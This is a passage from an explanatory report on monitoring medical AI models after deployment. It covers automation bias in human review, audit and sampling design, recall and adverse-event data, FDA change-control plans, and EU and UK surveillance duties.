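| Model alone, familiar cases | 68.4% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
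| Model alone, unfamiliar cases | 55.0% | 56.1% | 76.6% |
| People alone, familiar cases | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| People alone, unfamiliar cases | 55.9% | 54.5% | 68.4% |
| Agreement with the model on unfamiliar cases, compared with familiar ones | Lower in all three groups | Significantly lower in one group of three | Significantly higher in one group of three |

People relied less on the model where it was less accurate in one task and perhaps in a second, but not in the third. In the profession task, they may have relied on the model when a biography was short because it gave them little information, although the model was also less accurate on short biographies.

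Even the clear result for pretrial violations may not mean that people distrusted the model. People who never saw its predictions also agreed with it less on young defendants, because they and the model judged these defendants differently. Those who saw the predictions agreed less with both the correct and the wrong ones. In every group, people who had the model's help were less accurate than the model alone on familiar cases, and no group was significantly more accurate than the model on unfamiliar ones.

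These results count less against human review than they seem to, because the reviewers had only the information given to the model, either the same seven details about each defendant or the same text. On young defendants, people and models both did only slightly better than a coin toss. Hotline workers could check the records, but the reviewers in these experiments could not find out more about a case.

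The researchers also tried an interactive display, which let people change a detail and see how the prediction changed. People who used it weren't significantly more accurate than those who saw a fixed display, or less likely to accept wrong predictions. In the two criminal-justice tasks, people who used the interactive display found the help more useful. They were also more likely to name certain personal characteristics as important to their decisions, including age in one task, and race and sex in the other.

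In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked whether people notice a single odd case. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments. The pricing model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom.

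For ordinary apartments, people who saw the model's prediction made better estimates than people who didn't, though they would have done even better by copying the model. But for a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that the model overpriced, people who saw the prediction were closer to the true price than the model was, but further from it than people who didn't see the prediction.

People who saw the model's formula corrected the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers suspect that the additional numbers distracted them from the odd layout. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) similarly found, in *Misplaced Trust*, that all four kinds of information they tried giving people about a system increased trust in its recommendations.

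Two changes seemed to help in the apartment experiments. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer did any harm. This supports independent judgement, but only through a comparison between separate experiments. The second change was a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The evidence for it is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned the warning, and people who received it corrected the inflated prices more, whether or not they saw the formula. However, a person or software must know in advance that a case is unusual to give such a warning. The unusual apartments were also isolated cases, and if a hospital's whole patient population has changed, there may be no unusual cases that stand out.

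All these participants were laypeople, so the experiments probably understate what an expert with years of training, such as a radiologist, can correct. They could also understate automation bias, since a crowdworker with no time limit has less reason to take shortcuts than a radiologist with 50 films to read.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The X-ray fault would put readers at risk of omission errors, because all the additional misses are films the system did not flag.

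Readers get little practice in catching such errors when the model is good. Even after the fault, a reader who passed every unflagged film without looking would nearly always be right and would seldom learn of the exceptions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which people's reliance on a system varied with the accuracy they had observed, and others in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. People over-relied less when they knew they would have to account for their decisions.

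Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore a system after seeing it make errors, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Doctors may therefore keep overriding a faulty model after their hospital has repaired it.

### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the fullest case against relying on review in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 laws and other policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms used in government, and he argues that most evidence shows people can't provide that oversight.

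People often defer to a system, and training reduces this but doesn't eliminate it. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When people override a system, they often pick the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

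Explanations don't reliably help either, and can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also sees a contradiction in asking staff to check an algorithm that their agency typically adopted because it predicts better than they do. He thinks judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. Automation can also cause skills to decline, which makes it more doubtful that new hotline workers could match the experienced ones.

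Green's second objection is that review gives false reassurance and shifts blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, although no reviewer had chosen to buy the system. The chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The evidence on harmful overrides applies less directly to a model that has failed since its approval. In many of the studies, the model predicted better than the people who overrode it, so most overrides were bound to do harm. After a serious fault, the model may no longer be the better predictor, as in the sepsis example. But reviewers would have to notice this, and there is little reason to expect that they would, given how they defer to the model in normal times. Green acknowledges that the hotline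 workers overrode many errors, but counters with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

Green wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of review works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public approval. He does not want algorithms to act alone, and he sees some promise in having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer, as the readers in the last row of the first table do.

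### Whether clinicians can recognize a shift

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, are more hopeful about doctors. Their letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* explains how to identify common sources of dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, and how to limit the damage where possible. They do not test how often clinicians notice a shift in practice.

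The cases described earlier suggest that clinicians are more likely to recognize a shift if they can learn about its cause in some other way. During COVID-19, everyone at the hospital with the failing sepsis alert knew there was a new reason for fever. In the Scottish screening service, by contrast, the radiologists saw no sign in their own work that the software upgrade had affected the AI product.

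In a supplement to the letter, Finlayson and colleagues recommend a governance committee whose members understand both the AI system and its clinical use. They also advise hospitals to work with developers on a checklist and ongoing monitoring. These recommendations are closer to Green's view than the letter's title suggests. If the laboratory plans to change a test, a committee can find out beforehand and warn the doctors who use the model, while a single doctor may learn of the change only from a strange result.

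### Correcting cases without noticing the trend

Suppose four radiologists share the hospital's 200 films a day equally, so each reads 50, of which 5 show disease. Before the fault, the model misses disease in one of a reader's films every two days, and after the fault, in one every day. It also wrongly flags four or five of the reader's films a day, both before and after the fault. A reader who is always right would therefore disagree with the model about 5 times a day before the fault and 5.5 times after it.

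After the fault, the expected number of misses per reader in a working week rises from 2.5 to 5. Few people would notice, because about one ordinary week in ten has five or more misses, and about one week in ten after the fault has two or fewer. A radiologist could correct every missed film for weeks and still think the model was working as usual.

When people have no performance figures for a model, their reliance on it depends partly on how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about, according to three randomized experiments in Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Radiologists may therefore soon lose confidence in a model that starts missing obvious tumours, but they will have no reason to trust it less if it misses only faint ones, because it will still agree with them on the easy films.

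The hotline workers also seem to have corrected individual wrong scores without discovering the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs to its score. But the workers might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records.

A written tally of corrections would make a trend easier to see. The sample-size formula used for the error rate gives a rough idea of how long it would take to detect the X-ray fault, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection:

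| Share of the model's misses that readers catch | One reader's tally | Four readers' tallies combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 14 days | 3.5 days |
| Three quarters | 18 days | 4.5 days |
| One quarter | 50 days | 13 days |

The calculation counts every correction as right, but only later tests or a second reading of the films could confirm this. Readers who defer to the model make fewer corrections, so automation bias lets more missed cases through and delays the discovery of a fault.

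## Audits and incident reports

A tally of readers' corrections leaves out cases that both the reader and the model got wrong. An audit can find some of them because its sample can include cases that nobody questioned at the time.

### How an audit works

For the chest X-ray model, an audit could run like this:

1. Draw a sample of past films. In random sampling, every film has the same chance of selection. In stratified sampling, the hospital first sorts films into groups, such as flagged and unflagged, and draws a set number from each.
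2. Give the films to readers who can see neither the model's answer nor the original report.
3. Ask a further reader to settle any disagreements.
4. Compare the final verdict with the model's answer.
5. Write down a cause for each error, such as a badly positioned patient or a rare finding.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a study of software that drafts X-ray reports at a 12-hospital health system, included a review of randomly selected films, with each radiologist equally represented. The reviewers did not know who had read a film or whether that person had used the software, and they did not review their own work.

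Hiding the model's answer from reviewers prevents automation bias in their verdict, but showing it afterwards can also be useful. For *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists read 229 CT scans without the AI's output, and a third was available to settle disagreements. They then re-examined cases with the output visible, solely to study the errors. A second look can reveal something the experts missed, but a verdict that changes at that stage is no longer independent of the model, so an auditor should record it separately.

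Stratified sampling finds more errors for the same number of films reviewed. In an ordinary month, the X-ray model leaves about 4,920 films unflagged, and 60 of them show disease. Suppose a tenth of the unflagged films scored just below the threshold, and these include 45 of the 60 missed cases. A random sample of 200 unflagged films would contain two or three misses. A sample of 150 films from just below the threshold and 50 from the rest would contain about 14.

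To estimate the total number of misses in the month, the hospital has to weight the results. Each miss found just below the threshold counts as about 3 misses, but each one found among the lower-scoring films counts as 89, so one more or one fewer in that group changes the estimate a great deal. Sampling only borderline films would be a mistake. The lower-scoring films matter most if a fault makes the model confidently wrong, because the new misses will then have low scores.

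### Errors by the auditors

Expert readers disagree most about the cases an audit is meant to find. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists checked radiology reports for errors at two centres. At one centre they agreed on 98% of reports, but their agreement on reports with errors, a measure that ignores reports both considered sound, was only 79%. Those percentages imply that both radiologists found an error in about 40 of every 1,000 reports, and only one did in about 21.

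An auditor's mistakes can badly distort an audit when true misses are rare. Among 1,000 unflagged X-rays, about 12 show disease before the fault and 24 after it. Suppose an auditor recognizes 90% of diseased films and wrongly sees disease in 1% of healthy ones. The auditor would report about 21 misses before the fault, 10 of them healthy films, and about 31 after it. The reported number would rise by only about half even though the true number doubled.

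Having another expert re-read the 21 films should remove most of the imaginary misses. It won't catch the diseased film that the auditor passed as healthy, which is a reason to have two people read every film in the sample. Where later evidence exists, such as a CT scan or a biopsy, it is better than another opinion.

### Failures that nobody measures

An error rate counts only the kinds of error defined in advance, but the causes recorded in audits and incident reports can reveal others. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, has an appendix on the misdiagnosis of children when staff use a product outside its intended purpose. A hospital that tracks sensitivity in adults could see no change in that figure while children are being misdiagnosed. An auditor who notes that the patient was a child and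 the product was for adults has found a fault in how the hospital sends images to the software, so retraining the model would be the wrong remedy.

Recording the cause of an error can also show that the software was not at fault. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis in January 2019 and later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. The error would have counted as another false negative for the product, but the company investigated and attributed it to one of its analysts, not to the software.

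The American College of Radiology told the FDA that any failure in the flow, routing or processing of data needs a systematic root-cause analysis. The glucose feed that changed units was one such failure. An auditor who checks only whether the model's answer was right might record a missed diagnosis, while one who opens the original laboratory result would find the unit error.

Audits are poor at finding rare failures. If a fault affects one film in 1,000, a random audit of 200 films has only an 18% chance of including at least one affected film.

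### Agreement between clinicians and the model

Audits take experts' time, so hospitals often compare the model's answers with the reports radiologists write anyway. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found this method fairly common because it is simple. Ten interviewees were not monitoring AI at all, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage.

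Agreement can be a misleading substitute for accuracy. Suppose the hospital's radiologists correctly dismiss all 18 of the X-ray model's false flags each day. Their agreement with the model then depends on how many of its misses they catch:

| What the readers catch | Agreement before the fault | Agreement after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of the model's misses | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| A quarter of the misses | 90.8% | 90.5% |
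| None of the misses | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The least careful readers agree with the model most, and their agreement doesn't change when the model develops a fault. If readers also stopped questioning the model's flags, agreement would reach 100%. A rise in agreement, like the one at one of the two NHS sites in the FAMOS study, could therefore mean that the model improved or that readers became less careful, and confirmed diagnoses are needed to tell which.

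In a study at Northwell Health in New York, software checked more than 32,000 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to the trade outlet Respiratory Therapy, its results matched radiologists' readings on 97.8% of scans, but it missed 15% of the confirmed emboli. Agreement can be high despite these misses because most scans show no embolus. If one scan in ten shows one, missing 15% of them lowers agreement by only 1.5 percentage points.

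AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes how expert radiologists at Northwell adjudicated disagreements between radiologists and the software as part of a quality programme. When the radiologist had reported an embolus and the software had not, the experts sided with the radiologist 89.8% of the time, as DOTmed reported. So about one in ten of the software's apparent misses was probably not a miss. Reviewing disagreements is sensible because it directs the experts to a small set of doubtful scans.

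Radiologists working with the software had a sensitivity of 99.2%, but the true figure could be lower. If the experts reviewed only the scans on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, an embolus that both had missed would count as a correct negative. According to Ridley (2026), in *Week in Review*, one session at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology (ECR) dealt with the danger of AI and radiologists missing the same finding. To estimate how often this happens, people who see neither answer could reread a random sample of the scans that both called negative.

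Some products let radiologists click a button to reject the AI's finding. The clicks produce a list of cases that someone still has to check. In AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026), the speaker Morozov points out that a department's culture and leadership affect how its staff regard contradicting opinions. Few clicks could mean that the software is accurate, or that radiologists are too busy or wary to object.

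### Language models as label readers

A language model can read thousands of radiologists' reports and give each a yes-or-no label. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), the labels matched experts' labels 97% of the time. With uncertain cases excluded, the language model correctly labeled every report of an embolus and 92% of the reports without one.

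The paper's positive predictive value of 96% implies that about two thirds of the test reports described an embolus. In a hospital where only one report in ten does, the same error rates, including the specificity of 92%, would produce about 72 false labels for every 100 true ones. If the labels were compared with the AI product's answers, most of those 72 would look like emboli that the product had missed, so a person would have to read the reports before concluding that the product was at fault.

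Even a perfect extractor recovers only what the radiologist wrote. If the radiologist missed the embolus or deferred to the AI, the label is wrong too. The same limit applies to a method that a speaker from a radiology company described to the FDA in November 2024. The company's software drafts reports, which radiologists then edit. To check the drafts, the company randomly selected 3,000 reports, used a language model to compare each draft with the final version, and had a panel of radiologists judge how much the differences mattered. This works well for errors that the radiologist corrected, but an error left in place appears in both versions, so the comparison shows no difference.

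### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Software's output can't be compared with a radiologist's report if no radiologist writes one. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider whether software in the UK could report normal X-rays by itself. This could reduce radiologists' workload. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. UK rules on medical radiation currently prohibit fully autonomous reporting because a human operator has to sign the report.

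Hospitals normally find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which check a radiologist's report. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits are lost when no radiologist reports the film. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the films that the software has called normal. They also want local and national systems for reporting adverse events, but expect these won't be enough on their own because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

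Random re-reading would be slow to reveal a fault. In studies of autonomous reporting, software has achieved sensitivities above 99%, but only with specificities between 28% and 67%. Suppose the hospital with 200 films a day used software with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The software would report about 90 films a day as normal and miss one diseased film every five days. If radiologists re-read a random 5% of those 90, they would come across a miss about once every 100 days. If sensitivity then fell to 95%, the software would miss one diseased film a day, but the radiologists would still come across a miss only about once every 20 days.

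The hospital would also need to define "normal" before it could count errors. Nash and colleagues found no consensus on the definition, and readers may disagree about whether an old scar or the expected result of an operation is normal. They also mention that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that ignores the reason for the request won't recommend one. Comparing images would not reveal this omission, but an auditor with the referral letter could notice it.

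Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal films may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and they propose randomly allocating them some normal films as one remedy. The films re-read for audits could also serve this purpose.

### Recalls

Audits depend on each hospital's own effort, but recalls, in which a company corrects a product or removes it from use, are public and cover the whole market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Each event is one pairing of a recall number with a device, so the total is not a count of separate faults. The manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44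 to delay or loss of function.

Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) took place within a year of clearance. The survival analysis, which accounts for recently cleared devices having had no time for a late recall, also found that the risk was highest early on. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. This pattern suggests that many faults were present when the devices went on sale, since gradual drift should cause more problems later. Lee and colleagues similarly conclude that the FDA's 510(k) process, which does not require prospective testing on people, may overlook early failures.

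The study's data can't show how many recalls resulted from a distribution shift, because it has no cause category for that. The study also excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it would miss a drifting model that a supplier repaired with an ordinary update. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

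*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorization. Of those 43, 29 combined software with hardware. These combined devices had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for standalone software, so recall totals for AI devices may partly reflect faults in the hardware rather than the model.

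Both studies linked recalls to weak clinical evidence, but the strength of the link differed. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. In Ren's data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, the estimated recall rate was only 39% higher for devices missing information about such a study, and the uncertainty interval included no increase.

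Ren and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the FDA's adverse-event database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Among the rest, the most common problem was how people used the product (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and unexpected output (10).

### Adverse-event reports

The FDA's adverse-event database, known as MAUDE, collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, some of which manufacturers and hospitals must submit. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports linked to AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Just two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 63% of them. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but by its own breakdown the four most common product types add up to 82%.)

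These numbers don't show that the two products are unsafe. Nobody knows how often people used each device, so rates can't be compared, and the manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Many reports on the glucose monitor describe mistakes by users, such as one who used expired test strips. The database includes reports of two deaths, both in users of the same monitor, and the text of both reports indicates no connection with the device.

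The reports also lack the details needed to recognize a shift. None gives the location of the event, and 32% omit the date. Without a place or a date, an investigator can't tell whether several errors followed the same scanner upgrade.

Written accounts can still reveal details that the coded fields don't. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, both coded as malfunctions. According to the accounts, the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. The patients were not severely harmed, but the same failure could kill someone. Measures of a model's accuracy would not detect this failure because they don't check who receives the alerts.

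Incident reports can miss many model failures, such as poor calibration, because these are visible only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues point out that if a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease and only 30 have it, no single case would lead anyone to file a report. They add that doctors who find a product useless may ignore it instead of reporting it. They propose that manufacturers submit quarterly reports on changes in training data and conditions of use, with checks of performance in different groups.

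ECRI, a US nonprofit, has recently extended its reporting network for medical device problems to AI and begun to receive reports. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced this in November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He also said that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use, and was looking for hospitals to take part. Measuring performance over time across hospitals could supply the group-level evidence that individual reports lack. But Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, and there are no results yet.

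Schabacker also wants hospitals to audit their human reviewers. A hospital that requires a clinician to look at each AI-read X-ray still doesn't know how often a brief glance catches a serious error. It has to define what the reviewer should check and then test whether the check works, for example by comparing reviewers' decisions with an audit panel's verdicts on the same films. A radiologist can override one result, but Schabacker says the hospital should decide before the product goes into use who may suspend it for a whole department and who may declare it safe to switch on again.

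## Change-control plans and surveillance rules

Someone usually has to repair a suspended model before a hospital can switch it back on, and if the model is a medical device, its manufacturer may need permission for the repair. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, so a significant change generally needs a new submission. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 510(k) reviews of machine learning-enabled devices took a median of 151 days in 2024. If the hospital kept using the faulty chest X-ray model for that long, it would miss about 300 additional diseased films. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer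 get permission for the repair in advance.

### What a PCCP contains

Congress added PCCPs to US device law in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan as part of its application for the device, and the FDA reviews them together. In its current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends three parts. The last column shows what an invented plan for the chest X-ray model might contain:

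| Part | What the manufacturer sets out | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it plans, and how the device should perform after them | Retrain the model on films from new makes of X-ray machine, keeping sensitivity and specificity at 88% or higher |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed in advance | Test on 5,000 films from three hospitals that supplied no training data |
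| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | The model may improve on new machines but get worse on old ones, so each make needs its own result |

These are recommendations, and a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

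The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), has the same three parts. The FDA allows plans for changes that people make by hand and for changes that software makes automatically (continuous learning). It asks manufacturers to state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has a PCCP, because an update can alter the device's performance, its inputs or how staff should use it.

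The same edition defines a deviation as a case where the manufacturer does not or cannot follow the plan. Examples include a failure in retraining and a new version that misses its pass marks. If the X-ray model's manufacturer released a retrained version with 85% sensitivity, it would break its plan. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission. A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction.

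### Why a PCCP does not detect drift

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) authorizes changes to a model but doesn't specify when the model needs one. All three parts of the plan cover what happens after someone has decided to update the model. The manufacturer may decide never to update it, and the FDA does not count an unused plan as a deviation. A company could therefore let its model get worse for years and still comply with an excellent PCCP, although it might break other rules.

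The law allows the FDA to require a notification if a device doesn't function as intended under its change-control plan. Someone has to detect the malfunction before reporting it. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing AI in health care, the FDA covers detection in a separate 2025 draft guidance that discusses monitoring plans for data drift.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) does not help with some faults that monitoring finds, such as a broken glucose feed. When a virus changed what a fever indicated, the sepsis model might have needed a virus test result as a new input. The manufacturer could add that input under its PCCP only if it had planned for the change before the virus appeared.

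### From an alarm to an update

Suppose the X-ray model's manufacturer has the plan in the table, and a control chart signals that sensitivity has fallen. The response could run like this:

1. The hospital and the manufacturer look for the cause. They find that the hospital has bought a new make of X-ray machine.
2. The manufacturer checks the description of modifications. Retraining for new machines is in it, so no new submission is needed.
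3. The manufacturer collects films from the new machines and retrains the model as the protocol prescribes.
4. It tests the new version against the pass marks. If the version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.
5. If the version passes, the manufacturer records the change in its quality system, updates the labelling and releases the new version.
6. It tells users what has changed, and the hospital starts a new reference set for its own monitoring.

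The hospital should also decide at the start whether to suspend the model, because steps 2 to 5 could take months even without an FDA review.

Fibresolve, a product that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a real example of the middle steps. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how its manufacturer, IMVARIA, updated it under a PCCP that the FDA had authorized with the original device. Several of the researchers work for IMVARIA. The update was a planned improvement rather than a response to an alarm.

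Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air a person can breathe out. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1. A hospital should count the fallbacks, since a broken data feed could cause the software to use version 1 for every patient without anyone noticing.

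The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. To pass, version 2 had to be non-inferior to version 1, with sensitivity and specificity no more than 10 percentage points lower. It also had to meet the original device's targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
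| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, but the improvement is small. It detected 37 of the 83 patients with IPF, up from 34, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other patients, down from 29. The two versions differed on only 10 patients, so given these totals, version 2 must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones.

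The researchers report a p-value of 1.00 for the comparison, but this may not measure improvement. Each version flagged 63 patients, so a test of how often the two versions flag patients would give exactly 1.00, whichever patients they flagged. A test on the eight corrections and two new errors gives a p-value of about 0.11. This is still weak evidence that version 2 is better, but the plan required only that it not be much worse.

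A 10-point margin is generous when sensitivity is 41%, because version 2 could in principle have missed almost a quarter of the patients that version 1 detected and still passed. With the same margin and a large enough test set, the X-ray model's manufacturer could release an update that lowered sensitivity from 90% to 82%, nearly as large a fall as the original fault. A series of such updates could do more harm if the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one. Keeping the original targets, as IMVARIA did, limits the total decline.

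The 300 patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison precise and costs far less than a new clinical study. But these older cases can't show how either version performs on the scanners and patients of 2026. That may be acceptable for a planned improvement. If the manufacturer had retrained the model in response to drift, it would also have needed recent cases, because an update can pass a test on old data without fixing the fault.

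Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say the framework includes continuous monitoring for drift, but they don't describe a monitor, an alarm threshold or the notice users received. The study is good evidence that a company can carry out a modest update under a PCCP, but it provides no evidence on whether PCCPs shorten the time from a fault to its repair.

### How many devices have a PCCP

Most manufacturers don't use PCCPs. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

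The researchers also checked the public information about each plan for four elements that the FDA recommends. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74%, an impact assessment for 72%, and all four for 72%. The full plans, which the FDA reviews, may contain elements missing from the public versions, because manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. But a hospital has only the public version, and it needs to know what a supplier may change without asking permission.

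Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used notices in the software, 30% used direct messages and 18% used release notes. Over half used at least two of these. A doctor is unlikely to reread the instructions for a product in daily use, so the most common method may be the easiest to overlook. An unnoticed update can also make the hospital's own monitoring harder to interpret, since a jump in the share of flagged films could come from the new version or from a change in the patients.

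Almarie and colleagues got a much higher figure, finding PCCPs in the summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). If both studies had counted the same thing, only 15 plans would be left for 2023 and 2025 combined, which is hard to believe given that the FDA published its final guidance in December 2024. The studies probably defined a plan differently. By either count, more than four in five devices had no plan.

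Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may not have planned any significant changes. Manufacturers also have to predict their changes in detail, which is easier for routine retraining than for a response to an unexpected fault.

### The 9% figure

Dolin and colleagues cite an earlier review for the claim that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a surveillance plan, but this claim needs more caution. The number appears to come from a study of the public summaries of 692 devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2023. Of these summaries, 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for postmarket surveillance.

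A prospective study, which collects new data from a set date onwards, is more demanding than a plan. A manufacturer could have a detailed plan for checking complaints and error rates without running such a study, and might not mention the plan in a public summary. But a surveillance study need not look for drift, so some of the 62 devices may have no way of detecting it. The 9% figure also does not measure monitoring by hospitals. It shows that the public record rarely describes surveillance, but the true share of devices under surveillance could be higher or lower.

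### US duties after sale

US law requires adverse-event reporting for all devices. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or about a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too.

This duty begins when someone learns of an event, so it works poorly for detecting a decline that shows only across many cases. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of devices cleared up to July 2023, found adverse-event reports for only 5.2% of them. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to add AI-specific risks to its reporting categories, according to MedTech Dive. That could make the reports more informative, but it wouldn't help with errors that nobody notices.

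Under Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may order a particular manufacturer to collect and analyse more data on a device already on sale. But the agency has called this authority limited and said it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much, according to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025).

Paragon, a think tank, would concentrate surveillance on devices whose output gives objective grounds for concern. This would save money, but the X-ray fault would give no such grounds until someone measured the miss rate, so a targeted scheme still needs some basic monitoring of every device. The hospital association wants manufacturers to have monitoring duties ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance.

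Some software is exempt from all of these duties because a person is supposed to check it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must, among other things, let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion relies on the kind of case review that automation bias undermines. If doctors stop reviewing the recommendations, device law doesn't require anyone to check whether the software has gotten worse.

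Congress told the FDA to assess whether it needs stronger powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment, and to report within 90 days of the passage of the agency's 2026 budget. Some argue that the existing powers are flexible enough.

### EU and UK duties

The EU's AI Act has separate articles on monitoring and human oversight. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its manufacturer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must follow a written plan and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This requirement is closer to a duty to detect drift than anything in the US rules for ordinary devices. But the article doesn't prescribe a statistical test, a sample size or a maximum detection delay, so a provider could comply with a monitor that takes a year to detect the X-ray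 fault.

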